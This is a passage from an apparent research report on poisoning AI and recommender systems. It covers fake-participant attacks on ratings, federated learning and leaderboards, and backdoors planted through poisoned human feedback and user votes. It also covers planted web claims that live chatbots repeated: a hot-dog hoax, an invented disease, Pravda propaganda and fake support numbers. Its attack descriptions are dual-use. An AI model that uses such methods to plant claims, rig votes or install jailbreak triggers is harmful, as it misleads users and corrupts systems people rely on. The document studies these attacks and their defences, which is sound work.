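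The success of a planted passage also depends on how many pages compete with it. Many of these experiments use factual questions and a collection drawn from Wikipedia, where only a few passages may contain the answer. The open web has thousands of pages about who runs a famous company, and an attacker would have to outrank most of them. But it may have no pages about a new product or an obscure person. In that case, planted pages could fill the results much as they did in *PoisonedRAG*, and voting and contradiction checks would have no legitimate pages to compare them with.

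Attackers in these experiments also know the question in advance and can write passages to match it. Real users ask in their own words, and may ask follow-up questions that expose a false answer. Zou and colleagues tried rewording the question as a defence, but it did not stop their attack, so an attacker probably doesn't need to guess the exact wording.

The laboratory results apply more directly to a company's internal documents than to the open web. An internal collection may hold only one or two pages on a subject, and it has no outside links to help rank them. But the company can record which employee added each document, so it can count the different authors behind a claim as well as the passages that support it. A search of the open web usually cannot do this. A false document added by a thief using a real employee's login would still count as that employee's.

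## Experiments with fake participants in ratings, feedback and shared training

Product ratings, chatbot feedback and federated learning updates all come from accounts or devices, so an attacker needs these more than web pages. Researchers usually study such attacks by adding fake participants to a copy of a real dataset and measuring what changes. The oldest studies are of recommender systems, which use other customers' ratings to predict what a customer will like. Researchers in this field call the fake customers shills.

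### Fake users on a film site

In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) added 25, 50 or 100 fake users to data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by their research group. The data contained about a million ratings from 7,463 users. In the stronger version of the attack, each fake user gave the top rating to 22 target films and rated every other film close to its average, to resemble as many real users as possible.

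One common recommendation method finds the 20 people whose past ratings are most like a user's and suggests what they enjoyed. With 100 fake users in the data, the average number of target films in a user's top 40 rose from 0.57 to about 11. The same attack raised the number only from 0.24 to about 0.5 under a second method, which looks for films similar to those the user has already rated highly. A fake user's five-star ratings never enter the second method's predictions directly and can only change which films it treats as similar, which probably explains much of the difference. One attempt to make the target films appear less often under this method instead made them appear more than three times as often.

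The 100 fakes made up only 1.3% of users, but each rated nearly all of the site's 3,404 films. Together they supplied about 340,000 ratings, a quarter of the final total. The average real user had rated 134 films. Lam and Riedl acknowledge that a site could easily catch these fakes by looking for accounts with too many ratings. If fakes rated only as many films as real users do, the attacker would need about 2,500 accounts to supply the same number of ratings, though the attack might work with fewer.

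A site that watched only its overall accuracy could miss the attack, because the average prediction error rose by at most 0.023 points on a five-point scale. Under the first method, films with few ratings were the easiest to push. This helps dishonest sellers of new products, who also have the most to gain. Lam and Riedl suggest starting new items with ratings from professional critics or trusted volunteers. One MovieLens user was convinced that people were already shilling new films on the site, but the researchers looked for evidence and found none.

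### Profiles written by a language model

An attacker can now use a language model to invent fake customers. In *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini work out what sort of person would want the target product, then play that person. Each fake customer picked other products to suit its supposed tastes, then rated and reviewed them. The reviews mentioned features those products shared with the target, so that a recommender that uses review text would link them to it. The attacker needed no access to real customers' records.

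The researchers tested this on Amazon data for books, car accessories and pet supplies, adding fake customers equal to 5% of the number of real users. In one system that used only ratings, the target book reached the top ten for 18.9% of users. A much simpler attack, whose fake customers gave the highest ratings to popular books and the lowest to random ones, did about as well. In systems that also read reviews, the invented customers usually beat the simpler attacks, but the target appeared in only 0.3–2.7% of top-ten lists. Their main advantage may be that they are harder to detect. Two existing detectors did worse on them than on any other fake customers in the study, though most detectors of this kind were designed for ratings, not text.

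Newer detectors do use text. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first flags users who are suspiciously similar to another user or who favour unpopular items. A language model then reads the titles and descriptions of everything a flagged user has chosen and assesses whether a real person would have made those choices. Across six kinds of attack on three datasets, this method caught at least 99% of the fakes on average, while four older detectors averaged between 21% and 95%. It also caught at least 96% of the fakes from two attacks that were not used in its training.

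None of those attacks used profiles written by a language model, so the results don't show whether the detector would catch an invented customer with coherent tastes. The detector also wrongly flagged 0.51% of honest users in Amazon clothing data. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 honest customers and 100 fakes would flag about 51 honest people, who would make up about a third of everyone flagged even if the detector caught every fake.

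Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026), in *TH-GNN*, tested a detector directly on the profiles that Gu and colleagues' method produces. The detector combines the text of the reviews with data on which users reviewed which items and whether an account's reviews arrived in bursts. It scored 0.825 on F1, a measure that combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged accounts that are fake. The best text-only detector scored 0.716. Swarup and colleagues call that detector SemanticShield, but they describe it as looking for reviews that differ from the average honest user's, whereas Li, Zhou and colleagues' original SemanticShield reads product descriptions. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the original would have scored.

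Swarup and colleagues report a false-alarm rate below 4.5%. On a site with 1,000 honest users and five fakes, the lowest proportion they tested, a 4.5% rate would mean flagging 45 honest people to catch at most five fakes, for an F1 score below 0.2. Either the real rate was much lower on such sites or the reported average reflects easier conditions. The timing clue may also be unreliable, because a patient attacker could spread the reviews over several months.

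A detector that works well against one kind of fake can fail against another. *AlignPoison* (2026) attacked recommenders that generate suggestions in much the way a language model generates text. An established detector, which spreads suspicion from one account to another, caught between 0.0% and 1.2% of the fakes when set to flag 1% of honest users, no better than picking accounts at random. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' tests, a similar detector had caught 77–95% of fakes on average.

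An attacker with access to real profiles may be able to copy them instead of inventing new ones. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026) describes fakes that copy a real user's history, and treats them as a known limit on detection. If an attacker copies 50 different customers and adds the same product to each history, every fake has a real person's habits. The site would have to look for the copying itself or for the product that all 50 share.

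### Fake devices in federated learning

The server in federated learning has even less information to check, because it sees only updates, not the records behind them. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, showed that two fake participants can be enough for an attack. They had ten honest participants train a model to read handwritten digits, each holding examples of only one digit. They then added fake participants whose data consisted of 1s labelled as 7s. One fake made the model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and two raised this to 96.2%. The model still read the other digits almost as well as before.

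Two fakes were enough because only one honest participant had correctly labelled 1s, so the fakes outnumbered that participant two to one. They would have had far less influence if a thousand phones had held examples of every digit. The experiment is good evidence that knowledge held by few participants is easy to overwrite. The only hospital treating some disease would be in the same position as the participant with the 1s.

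Krum, the defence described earlier, requires the server to assume a limit on the number of hostile participants. Fung and colleagues wanted a defence without that assumption. Their method, FoolsGold, relies on the fact that fakes with a common goal send similar updates. It works as follows:

1. The server adds up all the updates that each participant has sent so far.
2. It compares the direction of every participant's total with everyone else's, on a scale where 1 means identical.
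3. It takes each participant's closest match and subtracts that similarity from 1 to get a weight.
4. It rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, then pushes low weights towards 0 and high ones towards 1.

Suppose 990 fakes have a similarity of 0.95 to one another, while ten honest participants have a similarity of 0.1 to their closest match. Subtracting each similarity from 1 gives weights of 0.05 for the fakes and 0.9 for the honest participants, and rescaling turns these into about 0.056 and 1. The fakes would still outweigh the honest participants, because their weights add up to 55 and the honest ones to only 10. The final step reduces each fake's weight to zero. Fung and colleagues ran an attack with these numbers of participants, and FoolsGold stopped it. When they removed the final step, the attack succeeded.

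In the researchers' tests, Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates, failed once fakes made up more than about a third of the participants, even though its settings included the expected number of fakes. FoolsGold did better as the number of fakes grew, because there were more matching updates to detect.

### Honest participants who look alike

FoolsGold penalizes participants whose updates are similar, which can include honest ones. Two hospitals in the same town may treat much the same patients, so their updates will tend to point the same way. In one test on network traffic data, FoolsGold penalized an honest participant for resembling the attacker. Fung and colleagues include a correction that compares two similar participants and reduces the penalty on the one whose closest match is weaker. False alarms increased without this correction.

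In another test, each honest participant had a random sample of the same data. The attack still succeeded less than 1% of the time, because each participant trains on random batches, which keeps honest updates somewhat different. But no test had more than 50 honest participants. FoolsGold scores each participant by how similar its updates are to those of its closest match, and with a million phones, most would probably have a close match.

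Comparing every participant with every other also becomes impractical as their number grows. A thousand participants make about 500,000 pairs, and a million make about 500 billion. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) finds FoolsGold much more resistant to fakes than plain averaging but criticizes it for scaling poorly, and proposes a successor, SybilWall, for networks without a central server. FoolsGold also requires the server to see each participant's update, so it cannot work in federated systems that hide individual updates to protect privacy.

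FoolsGold also misses fakes that don't look alike. It did worst against a single attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble, so Fung and colleagues ran Multi-Krum alongside it to handle that case. They then attacked their own defence by adding opposite random noise to the updates of two fakes, which made the two look different but cancelled out when the server combined them. The attack worked when FoolsGold compared every parameter of the model. It failed when FoolsGold compared only the 10% of parameters that mattered most to the model's output, or a smaller share. Narrowing the comparison to about 1% made honest participants look like fakes working together and began to reduce accuracy.

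A more patient attacker could have each fake send its harmful update only when that update would not look too much like the others. Fung and colleagues estimate that, at a strict setting, this would take at least ten fakes for every honest participant with correct data about the target. Under plain averaging, the attacker needs only slightly more fakes than there are such participants. FoolsGold therefore raises the number of fakes needed about tenfold but does not rule out the attack.

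### Fakes that know nothing about the data

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, argue that an attacker can create new participants instead of hacking real phones, using free software that imitates many Android phones on one computer. They do not give a price for this. They were replying to researchers who had argued that large federated systems are safe in practice, because hacking phones is expensive and an attacker might control only 0.01% of the participants. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) places fake participants at the simplest end of a range of attackers ordered by impact and cost.

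Fake phones have no real data to work from, so Cao and Gong designed an attack that needs none. The attacker generates a useless model with random parameters, and every fake phone sends an enlarged update pointing from the current shared model towards the useless one. With 1,000 honest participants and plain averaging, ten fakes reduced the shared model to guessing. Blanchard and colleagues had already proved that a single hostile participant can move a plain average anywhere.

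Fake participants also reduced accuracy when the server used stronger defences. One of these, trimmed mean, discards the highest and lowest values proposed for each parameter before averaging the rest. Cao and Gong gave the server the exact number of fakes so that it could discard the right number of values. On a dataset of shopping records, 100 fakes still cut the model's accuracy by 32%, and 250 cut it by 49%. Limiting the size of each update helped only partly. On pictures of clothing, the server could reach at most 68% accuracy under attack, compared with 85% without an attack.

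However, all the fakes in a round send the same update. FoolsGold should detect this immediately, but Cao and Gong did not test their attack against it. An attacker could vary the updates, as Fung and colleagues did with noise, but neither set of experiments shows how much damage the attack would still do. Scale is another obstacle, because fakes equal to 10% of a service's ten million phones would number a million, and that many new phones might attract attention even if one computer can imitate them cheaply.

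### Paid labellers and thumbs-up votes

Developers also tune chatbots on people's comparisons of answers, using the scoring model described earlier. A dishonest labeller could prefer the harmful answer whenever a request contains a trigger word and judge everything else honestly. Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) is about this kind of attack. A jailbreak gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and a universal one works on any such request, so the attacker would not have to plant an example for every harmful question.

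An attacker may need a fairly large number of false comparisons, because they must mislead the scoring model and, through it, the chatbot. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data in the attacks described earlier, but a few people might be able to supply that share. For illustration, if a developer collects 50,000 comparisons and each labeller supplies 1,000, five dishonest labellers could supply the 10%. It is also unclear whether the share of false comparisons matters more than the number. Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted examples mattered more in fine-tuning, but their examples were written answers, not comparisons.

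In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel and colleagues describe an attack by an ordinary user, who can only vote on what the chatbot writes. The attacker's prompt leads the model to randomly state a falsehood in some responses but not others, and the attacker rewards the false ones. After training on this feedback, the model repeated the falsehood to people whose prompts contained no such instructions. A few hundred votes had a measurable effect, even when the researchers mixed in honest feedback.

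An attacker doesn't need many accounts to cast a few hundred votes, since one person voting ten times a day would cast 300 in a month. This attack therefore seems easier than the others, though a company may train on only a sample of the votes it receives. If it used one vote in a hundred, the attacker would have to cast 30,000 to get 300 into training. Limiting how many votes from each account can enter training seems a sensible precaution, since it would barely affect honest users.

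### Votes on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public site that ranks language models by popular vote. Visitors see two answers from unnamed models and pick the better one. A developer who wants to raise its model's rank by voting for it must therefore work out which answers came from that model, for instance by training a classifier to recognize its style.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that voting only in comparisons that include the attacker's model is an inefficient way to cheat. The site had more than 190 models, so any one of them appeared in only about 1% of comparisons, and an attacker would need about 50,000 comparisons to cast 500 useful votes. But a model's rank also depends on its rivals' scores. If a rival is four points ahead, votes that lower its score by five points will move the attacker's model up a place, even if that model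 appears in none of those comparisons. The researchers' better strategy uses every comparison in this way. In simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes, a few hundred new votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

A few hundred votes is less than 0.1% of 1.7 million, but models close together in the ranking may be separated by very small differences, and passing a near neighbour is easier than moving from the middle to the top. The finding is better evidence that small differences in rank mean little than that anyone can push a model to first place.

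Requiring a login would let the site limit how often each account votes, though it would not stop a determined attacker. For illustration, if the limit were 20 votes a day and the attacker needed 500 votes, they could use 25 accounts for one day or one account for 25 days. The limit does little against somebody who can wait, unless the site also caps each account's total. The site can also look for suspicious patterns, such as an account that always votes against the same rival. An attacker could hide this pattern by voting honestly half of the time, but would then need to cast at least twice as many votes. The researchers tested several defences and still call for continued efforts to prevent vote rigging.

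### Comparing the price of an attack

The number of accounts in these experiments means little without the number of records each account may supply, so the table gives both where possible.

| Setting | Size of the attack | What a fake participant needs | Effect of checks on the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film ratings | 100 accounts among 7,463 users, each rating nearly every film | An account and a believable history | A limit on ratings per account could raise the number to about 2,500 |
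| Federated learning | 2 fakes among 12 participants, or 100 added to 1,000 | A real or imitated device | FoolsGold raises the number about tenfold |
| Labellers' comparisons | 10% of the comparisons | A labelling job | Not measured, but hiring checks apply to each person |
| Chatbot feedback | Hundreds of votes | A user account | Not measured, but a cap on votes per account would require more accounts |
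| Leaderboard votes | Hundreds of votes | Whatever the site asks of voters | A cap of 20 votes per account would turn 500 votes into 25 accounts |

A labelling job is probably the hardest of these to get, since someone has to approve the applicant, but it also gives each person the most influence. A chatbot account is easy to open, and each vote from it counts for little. Identity checks therefore seem most worthwhile for labellers, while a cap on votes would probably do more for chatbot feedback.

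All these results come from simulations. The film ratings, Amazon reviews and leaderboard votes came from real people, but the researchers added the fake participants to a copy of the data afterwards. They did not have to get the fakes through a sign-up page, pay for phone numbers or keep the fakes hidden from moderators for a month. The experiments therefore help estimate how many fake participants an attack needs, but not how much each one would cost.

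That price matters even when a technical defence works well, because the cost of an attack is the price of each fake multiplied by the number needed. Suppose an attacker faces 100 honest participants in a federated system and can create fakes for $0.10 each, the illustrative price used earlier. Under plain averaging, the attacker would need slightly more than 100 fakes, which would cost about $10. FoolsGold raises the number to about 1,000 and the cost to $100, which would deter almost nobody. An identity check that raised the price of a fake to $5 would bring the cost to about $500 without FoolsGold and about $5,000 with it.

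## Planted claims and campaigns observed in live chatbots

Simulated attacks leave out the safeguards that companies put around their products, whereas a planted claim that appears in a commercial chatbot's answers has got past all of them. But an outsider sees only the question, the answer and perhaps a few links, so they usually have to guess where the claim came from and whether anyone meant the chatbot to repeat it. Testers who made up the claim themselves have much less to guess.

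### A contest that never took place

Early in 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain received a tip that people were changing chatbots' answers by publishing articles on their own websites. He tested this by publishing "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal site, which gets little traffic. As he told Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the article claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was very popular among technology journalists and cited the results of a recent South Dakota contest that never happened.

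In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain reports that he spent 20 minutes planting the claim that he could eat more hot dogs than any other tech journalist on Earth. Within about 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating it to anyone who asked. Google's version appeared both in its Gemini chatbot and in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results.

The answers soon changed. On February 25, a reader commenting on *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) posted a new answer from xAI's chatbot Grok. It still named Germain as the reigning champion, but called him "self-proclaimed" and explained that the article was a deliberate fake. By then other people had written about the prank, and Grok had probably found their pages as well as his.

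Germain's test worked with a single page because nobody else had written about the subject. In the laboratory experiments on retrieval, planted passages also did best when they filled most of the search results. His result is good evidence that one page can supply the answer to a question that no other page addresses, but it doesn't show that one page could change what a chatbot says about a well-known company. It also doesn't give a success rate, because he tested only one claim.

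Germain used his own name, so an identity check would not have stopped him.

### A disease with an invented discoverer

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, had already run a similar test with a fake author. In early 2024, her team invented "bixonimania", a skin condition around the eyes. They described it in two blog posts and uploaded two papers about it to a preprint server, where scientists post work before peer review. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported the test in Nature, in *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*.

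The papers' lead author was listed as Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, a name that means "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine. The papers gave his affiliation as Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, neither of which exists. An image generator produced his portrait. The results section included the words "this entire paper is made up". Osmanovic Thunström told Nature that she chose the disease's name so that any doctor would recognise it as fake, because mania is a psychiatric term and no eye condition would be called a mania.

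Major chatbots repeated the claim within weeks. The Slop News reports that Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", while Gemini explained its causes and advised users to see an ophthalmologist. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, said the condition affected one person in 90,000.

This is the clearest case here of a synthetic identity lending authority to a false record, but it is hard to say how much the invented author contributed. The researchers did not test whether chatbots would respond differently to a version uploaded under a real name or with no author. Osmanovic Thunström called preprints "academia's sort of tabloids" and was surprised by how much influence the preprint server had. If the chatbots treated the papers as reliable because of where they appeared, a duller fake author or a real one might have worked just as well.

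An article in the medical journal Cureus then repeated the false claim, describing bixonimania as an emerging form of periorbital melanosis (darkening of the skin around the eyes) and linking it to blue light. Cureus retracted the article on March 30, 2026, after Nature contacted the journal. The preprint server has removed both fake papers.

A strict identity check at the preprint server would have stopped Izgubljenovic, though Osmanovic Thunström could have uploaded the same papers under her own name. It would not have prevented the article in Cureus, whose authors were presumably real people repeating something they had read. After that article was published, a chatbot searching for the disease could find what looked like independent confirmation that it existed.

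### Who is the Pravda network writing for?

Investigators have to infer both the purpose and the effect of propaganda. The Pravda network, the group of pro-Kremlin websites whose pages DFRLab found in Common Crawl, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Because so few people read the articles, some researchers suspect that the network publishes them for software to read.

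The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, named this tactic "LLM grooming". In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, its researchers describe only a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat Russian propaganda. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), who work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, go further in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. They say that the Pravda network is deliberately infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". This is good evidence of what Dougan hoped to do, or at least of what he wanted officials to believe, but weaker evidence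 of what the people who run Pravda intend.

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. It asked each chatbot about each story in three styles, which gave 450 answers, according to UNITED24 Media's *Researchers Reveal How Russia’s Propaganda Network “Infects” Leading AI Chatbots*. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33% of the answers.

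Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test and got a much lower figure (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review). On April 22, 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester, England, and Bern, Switzerland. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three were about false claims that the press had widely debunked, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites. In each city, they asked each chatbot every question in four separate sessions.

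| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| False claims | 15 | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated the false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Links to Pravda sites | From 7 of the 10 chatbots | In 8% of answers |

Part of the gap may come from how NewsGuard wrote its questions and counted the answers. Alyukov and colleagues say it used obscure prompts designed to get around the chatbots' safety filters and failed to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that mentioned it only to call it disinformation. NewsGuard had not released its full list of prompts or its scoring rules, so outsiders could not tell how much either choice mattered.

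Timing may matter too, because NewsGuard's report had been out for almost seven weeks by the second test, and journalists had written about it. One of the questions asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. It produced no links to Pravda, according to the appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. In a quick retest that the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published that November, ChatGPT and Copilot called the same story false and linked to fact-checkers. The chatbots may have improved, or they may simply have found the fact-checks. Grok's second answer about the hot dogs suggests that this can happen easily.

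The 5% is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots repeat propaganda either. Only 21 answers supported a false claim, and each question received 32 answers, so one or two questions could account for most of the 21. Results also varied widely by product. Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers, which was about 14 of the 21. Each audit used more than 400 answers but only about 15 claims, which the researchers chose because they knew they were false, so neither audit measures how often an ordinary user would encounter a false claim.

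It is also doubtful that Pravda caused most of the false answers in the second audit. Only four of the 21 false answers used a link to a Pravda site to support the claim. Pravda mostly copies and translates what other pro-Kremlin outlets publish, so a chatbot can pick up the same claim from the original. It might also agree with a leading question. The same problem affects NewsGuard's 33%, because a chatbot that repeats a story found on Pravda did not necessarily get it there.

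### Empty subjects and deliberate planting

Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, subjects that reliable sources have barely covered, for the chatbots' links to Pravda. The chatbots linked to Pravda 34 times, 14 times in answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 times in answers to questions that matched obscure Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. None of the 96 answers about the three widely debunked claims linked to Pravda.

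Nearly all the links came from Copilot. It gave only 80 of the answers to the ten narrower questions, so it may have linked to Pravda in around 40% of them, compared with 8% overall. Most of the answers that linked to Pravda treated the claim with some caution, but about ten presented the site as one side of conflicting reports, and only one warned that it was a source of disinformation.

Both data voids and deliberate planting could produce this pattern. Someone who floods the web with false pages will affect chatbots' answers mainly on subjects that few other pages cover, whatever their aim. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit such gaps would concentrate on obscure claims, whereas Pravda republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not the Western press has covered the story. This is a reasonable argument that Pravda doesn't choose its targets carefully, but a much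 weaker one that it isn't trying to influence chatbots, because an operation that can publish 3.6 million articles in a year has little need to be selective.

The two explanations mostly concern different things, since a data void explains how a false page reached a chatbot's answer and the operators' intentions explain why the page exists. Lawfare takes roughly this view, describing both deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots and false stories that seep into search results after fringe outlets repeat them. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of Russian state media in chatbots for the research group ISD, combines the two explanations and cites earlier findings that hostile states may be targeting data voids.

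The Harvard study's more useful finding is that a chatbot will pass one of these claims on to users only when they ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards then fail. Alyukov and colleagues want search engines to warn users about such subjects and to work with news organisations to cover them in advance. They also ask AI companies to release aggregated data on what people ask, which would do more to settle the argument than another 400 answers to questions researchers wrote.

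### Fake support lines and cloned shops

The motive is clearer in fraud, because someone profits when a victim calls a fraudulent number or pays a fraudulent shop. In September 2026, the Israeli security company Vigilance Security described a campaign it calls Dark Sourcery, in which fraudsters publish posts, reviews, documents and imitation help pages containing fake customer-service numbers for well-known companies. A person who asks a chatbot how to change a flight may get the fraudsters' number. Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that the researchers called some of the numbers and reached people who offered help with a booking or a bank account. The conversation could then turn to the caller's payment card.

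Vigilance says the campaign targets at least 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Chase and Airbnb. As ilSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* points out, this is the vendor's own count, not an independent one. It covers companies whose names the fraudsters use and doesn't measure how often chatbots give out a fake phone number. Nobody knows how many people have lost money.

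Other companies have found such fraud too, which makes its existence easier to believe. Gizmodo reports that Aurascape, another security firm, found fake support numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes scammers who target people looking for a number to report a fraud. These people have already lost money and are in a hurry, so they are more likely to give their details to a fake support agent.

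The fraudsters put the same number on many kinds of site, including university and government sites, forums and social networks. In Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*, one of the Vigilance researchers says that people trust a number when several sources seem to confirm it. Voting over passages has the same weakness. The repetition might also explain how fake numbers could reach answers about famous airlines, which are hardly data voids. Without a success rate, though, it's hard to know how well the method works.

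Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws. OpenAI closed their report because it could not reproduce the findings, and argued that a chatbot's answers vary from one query to the next. That variation is a reason to repeat the question more often and count the results. In the Harvard audit, whether a chatbot supported a false claim changed between repeated answers to the same question in 3–4% of cases for three of the chatbots and in 17% for Gemini. A single retest could easily miss a fake bank number that appears in one answer out of 20, but the number could still reach many customers.

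Other fraudsters copy whole shops. The British shoe and handbag seller Russell & Bromley went into administration, a form of insolvency, in January 2026, and the retailer Next absorbed it. The brand no longer has an official website, but people still search for it. Landymore, in *ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams*, reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley bags and got links to fraudulent copies of the shop. When the real site closed, it left a data void, and the copies became the best match for the customer's question because they no longer had to compete with the real site.

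*AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a later test in which the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed one, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. Risky sites appeared more often for smaller brands and in answers about regional websites, which again suggests that fake pages succeed most where there are few genuine ones.

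Podqi's rates probably overstate the amount of deliberate planting, because its risky sites included knockoff shops that may be trying to attract human customers rather than influence chatbots. This makes little difference to the shopper, but it means the 15% can't serve as an estimate of how often attacks on Perplexity succeed.

### Poisoning as protest

Some people who object to AI training plant bad text to make the models worse. Poison Fountain, the source of faulty documentation and code described earlier, appeared in January 2026, and the Reddit group r/poison promotes the same kind of protest. A site owner can list the pages crawlers should avoid in a file called robots.txt, but DFRLab notes that crawlers can ignore it. Serving bad text is a way to deter crawler operators from ignoring the file.

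Protesters cite the finding that 250 planted documents can give a model a backdoor, but most of what they plant has no trigger. Planting thousands of unrelated coding errors is closer to an attack on general quality, where the share of bad text matters. The 564 documents that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found in Common Crawl would make up less than 0.00003% of one monthly release. The share could grow if many more sites joined, or if a developer collected data from a source where protesters had concentrated their efforts.

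The protest may also miss its targets. DFRLab says that smaller developers and those who release open models are more likely to train on public archives and less likely to filter them rigorously, so bad text would tend to hurt them more than the large companies. If the text did work, it would harm the model's users, such as a programmer who copies its faulty code. A protester could answer that the protest is supposed to work this way, because developers will start asking permission only when careless crawling produces models that nobody wants. The argument is hypothetical for now, because nobody seems to have measured a trained model getting worse because of such text.

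### Telling retrieval from training

People often call a chatbot "poisoned" whether it learned a planted claim in training or found it in a search. Schneier's post about the hot-dog test has "training data" in its title, and a spokeswoman for Ask Silver suggested that somebody might have poisoned the model behind ChatGPT. Several kinds of evidence can help show which happened.

The delay between an article's publication and a chatbot repeating it is the easiest to check. Developers take months to collect data, train a model and release it, so a chatbot that repeats an article less than 24 hours after publication has almost certainly retrieved it rather than learned it in training. The same reasoning applies to any claim newer than the model's training data.

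Links in a chatbot's answer are limited evidence of where the answer came from. A link to a Pravda site shows that the search returned the page, but the answer may not have come from it. Alyukov and colleagues note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers.

Removing the page is a better test. If the chatbot stops repeating the claim once the page is gone from the search index, the model had not learned the claim firmly enough to repeat it without finding the page. Copies of the page can spoil this test, and Globes reports that archived copies of the fake support posts keep reaching chatbots after the originals are gone.

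Turning off search would be more direct, where the product allows it. A model that still describes bixonimania without web access may have learned about it in training, or it may be inventing symptoms, which a model trained to be helpful can do for any disease. The tester should therefore also ask about a made-up disease that has never appeared in print. Training on the papers is likely only if the model gives specific details of bixonimania, such as its supposed link to blue light, and nothing comparable for the second disease.

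DFRLab's test, in which a model completes an article from its opening, can also reveal whether the model was trained on that article. Llama 3.1 405B completed an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023, which may be why the model had memorised it. This is the only case here with strong evidence of training, but it doesn't show that a chatbot built on the model would tell people the story was true.

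By these criteria, the hot-dog answers came from retrieval. The first answers about bixonimania probably did too, since they appeared within weeks, though models trained since then may have learned about it from the preprints, the Cureus article or press coverage of the hoax. The fake support numbers and the links to Pravda also suggest retrieval. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that the cloned shops are no longer in ChatGPT's search index, which suggests that ChatGPT found them through retrieval rather than learning about them in training.

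Outsiders can detect planted text much more easily when a chatbot retrieves it than when a model was trained on it, so these cases don't show that planted text rarely gets into training. A controlled comparison would require a second model trained without the planted page, and normally only the developer could provide one.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A company can fix a retrieved falsehood in minutes by blocking the site. DFRLab says the only fix for a poisoned model is to retrain it in full, at great expense. This seems too strong, because in some of the experiments described earlier, ordinary fine-tuning removed most of a planted preference or switched off a backdoor. But the developer has to know what to look for, and blocking a website is easier.

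### Google's new rule

On May 15, 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to its definition of spam. The definition had previously covered web content designed to deceive users or manipulate Google's search systems in order to rank highly. The penalties did not change, and a site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google said it wanted to make clear that the policy covers all of Search (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google*, 2026). *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google says it was already enforcing these rules, so the new wording may not have changed what its systems do.

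The rule seems to cover Germain's article and the fake support numbers. It might not cover an honest mistake, because it concerns manipulation rather than accuracy. It also doesn't directly apply to ChatGPT or other products outside Google Search.

The policy may have reduced citations of lists in which a company ranks its own product first, much as Germain did with hot dogs. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that Ray, a search-marketing specialist, found a 38% drop in AI Overviews' citations of such lists. Even when an AI answer cited one of these lists, 83% of the time it left out the company that had put itself first. This is encouraging, but Google often adjusts its search systems, so a before-and-after comparison can't show that the policy caused the drop. Some of the lists may also have been accurate, so fewer citations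 do not necessarily mean fewer false answers.

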